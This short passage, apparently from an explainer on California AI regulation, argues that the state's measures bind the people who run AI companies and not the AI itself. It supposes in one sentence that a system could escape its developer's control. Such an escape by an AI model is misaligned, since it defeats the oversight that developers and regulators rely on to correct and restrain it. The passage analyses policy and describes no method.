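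All of these measures act on the people who run the companies, so they restrain an AI only while those people control it. If a system escaped its developer's control, California could fine the developer, but the fine would not penalize the AI.
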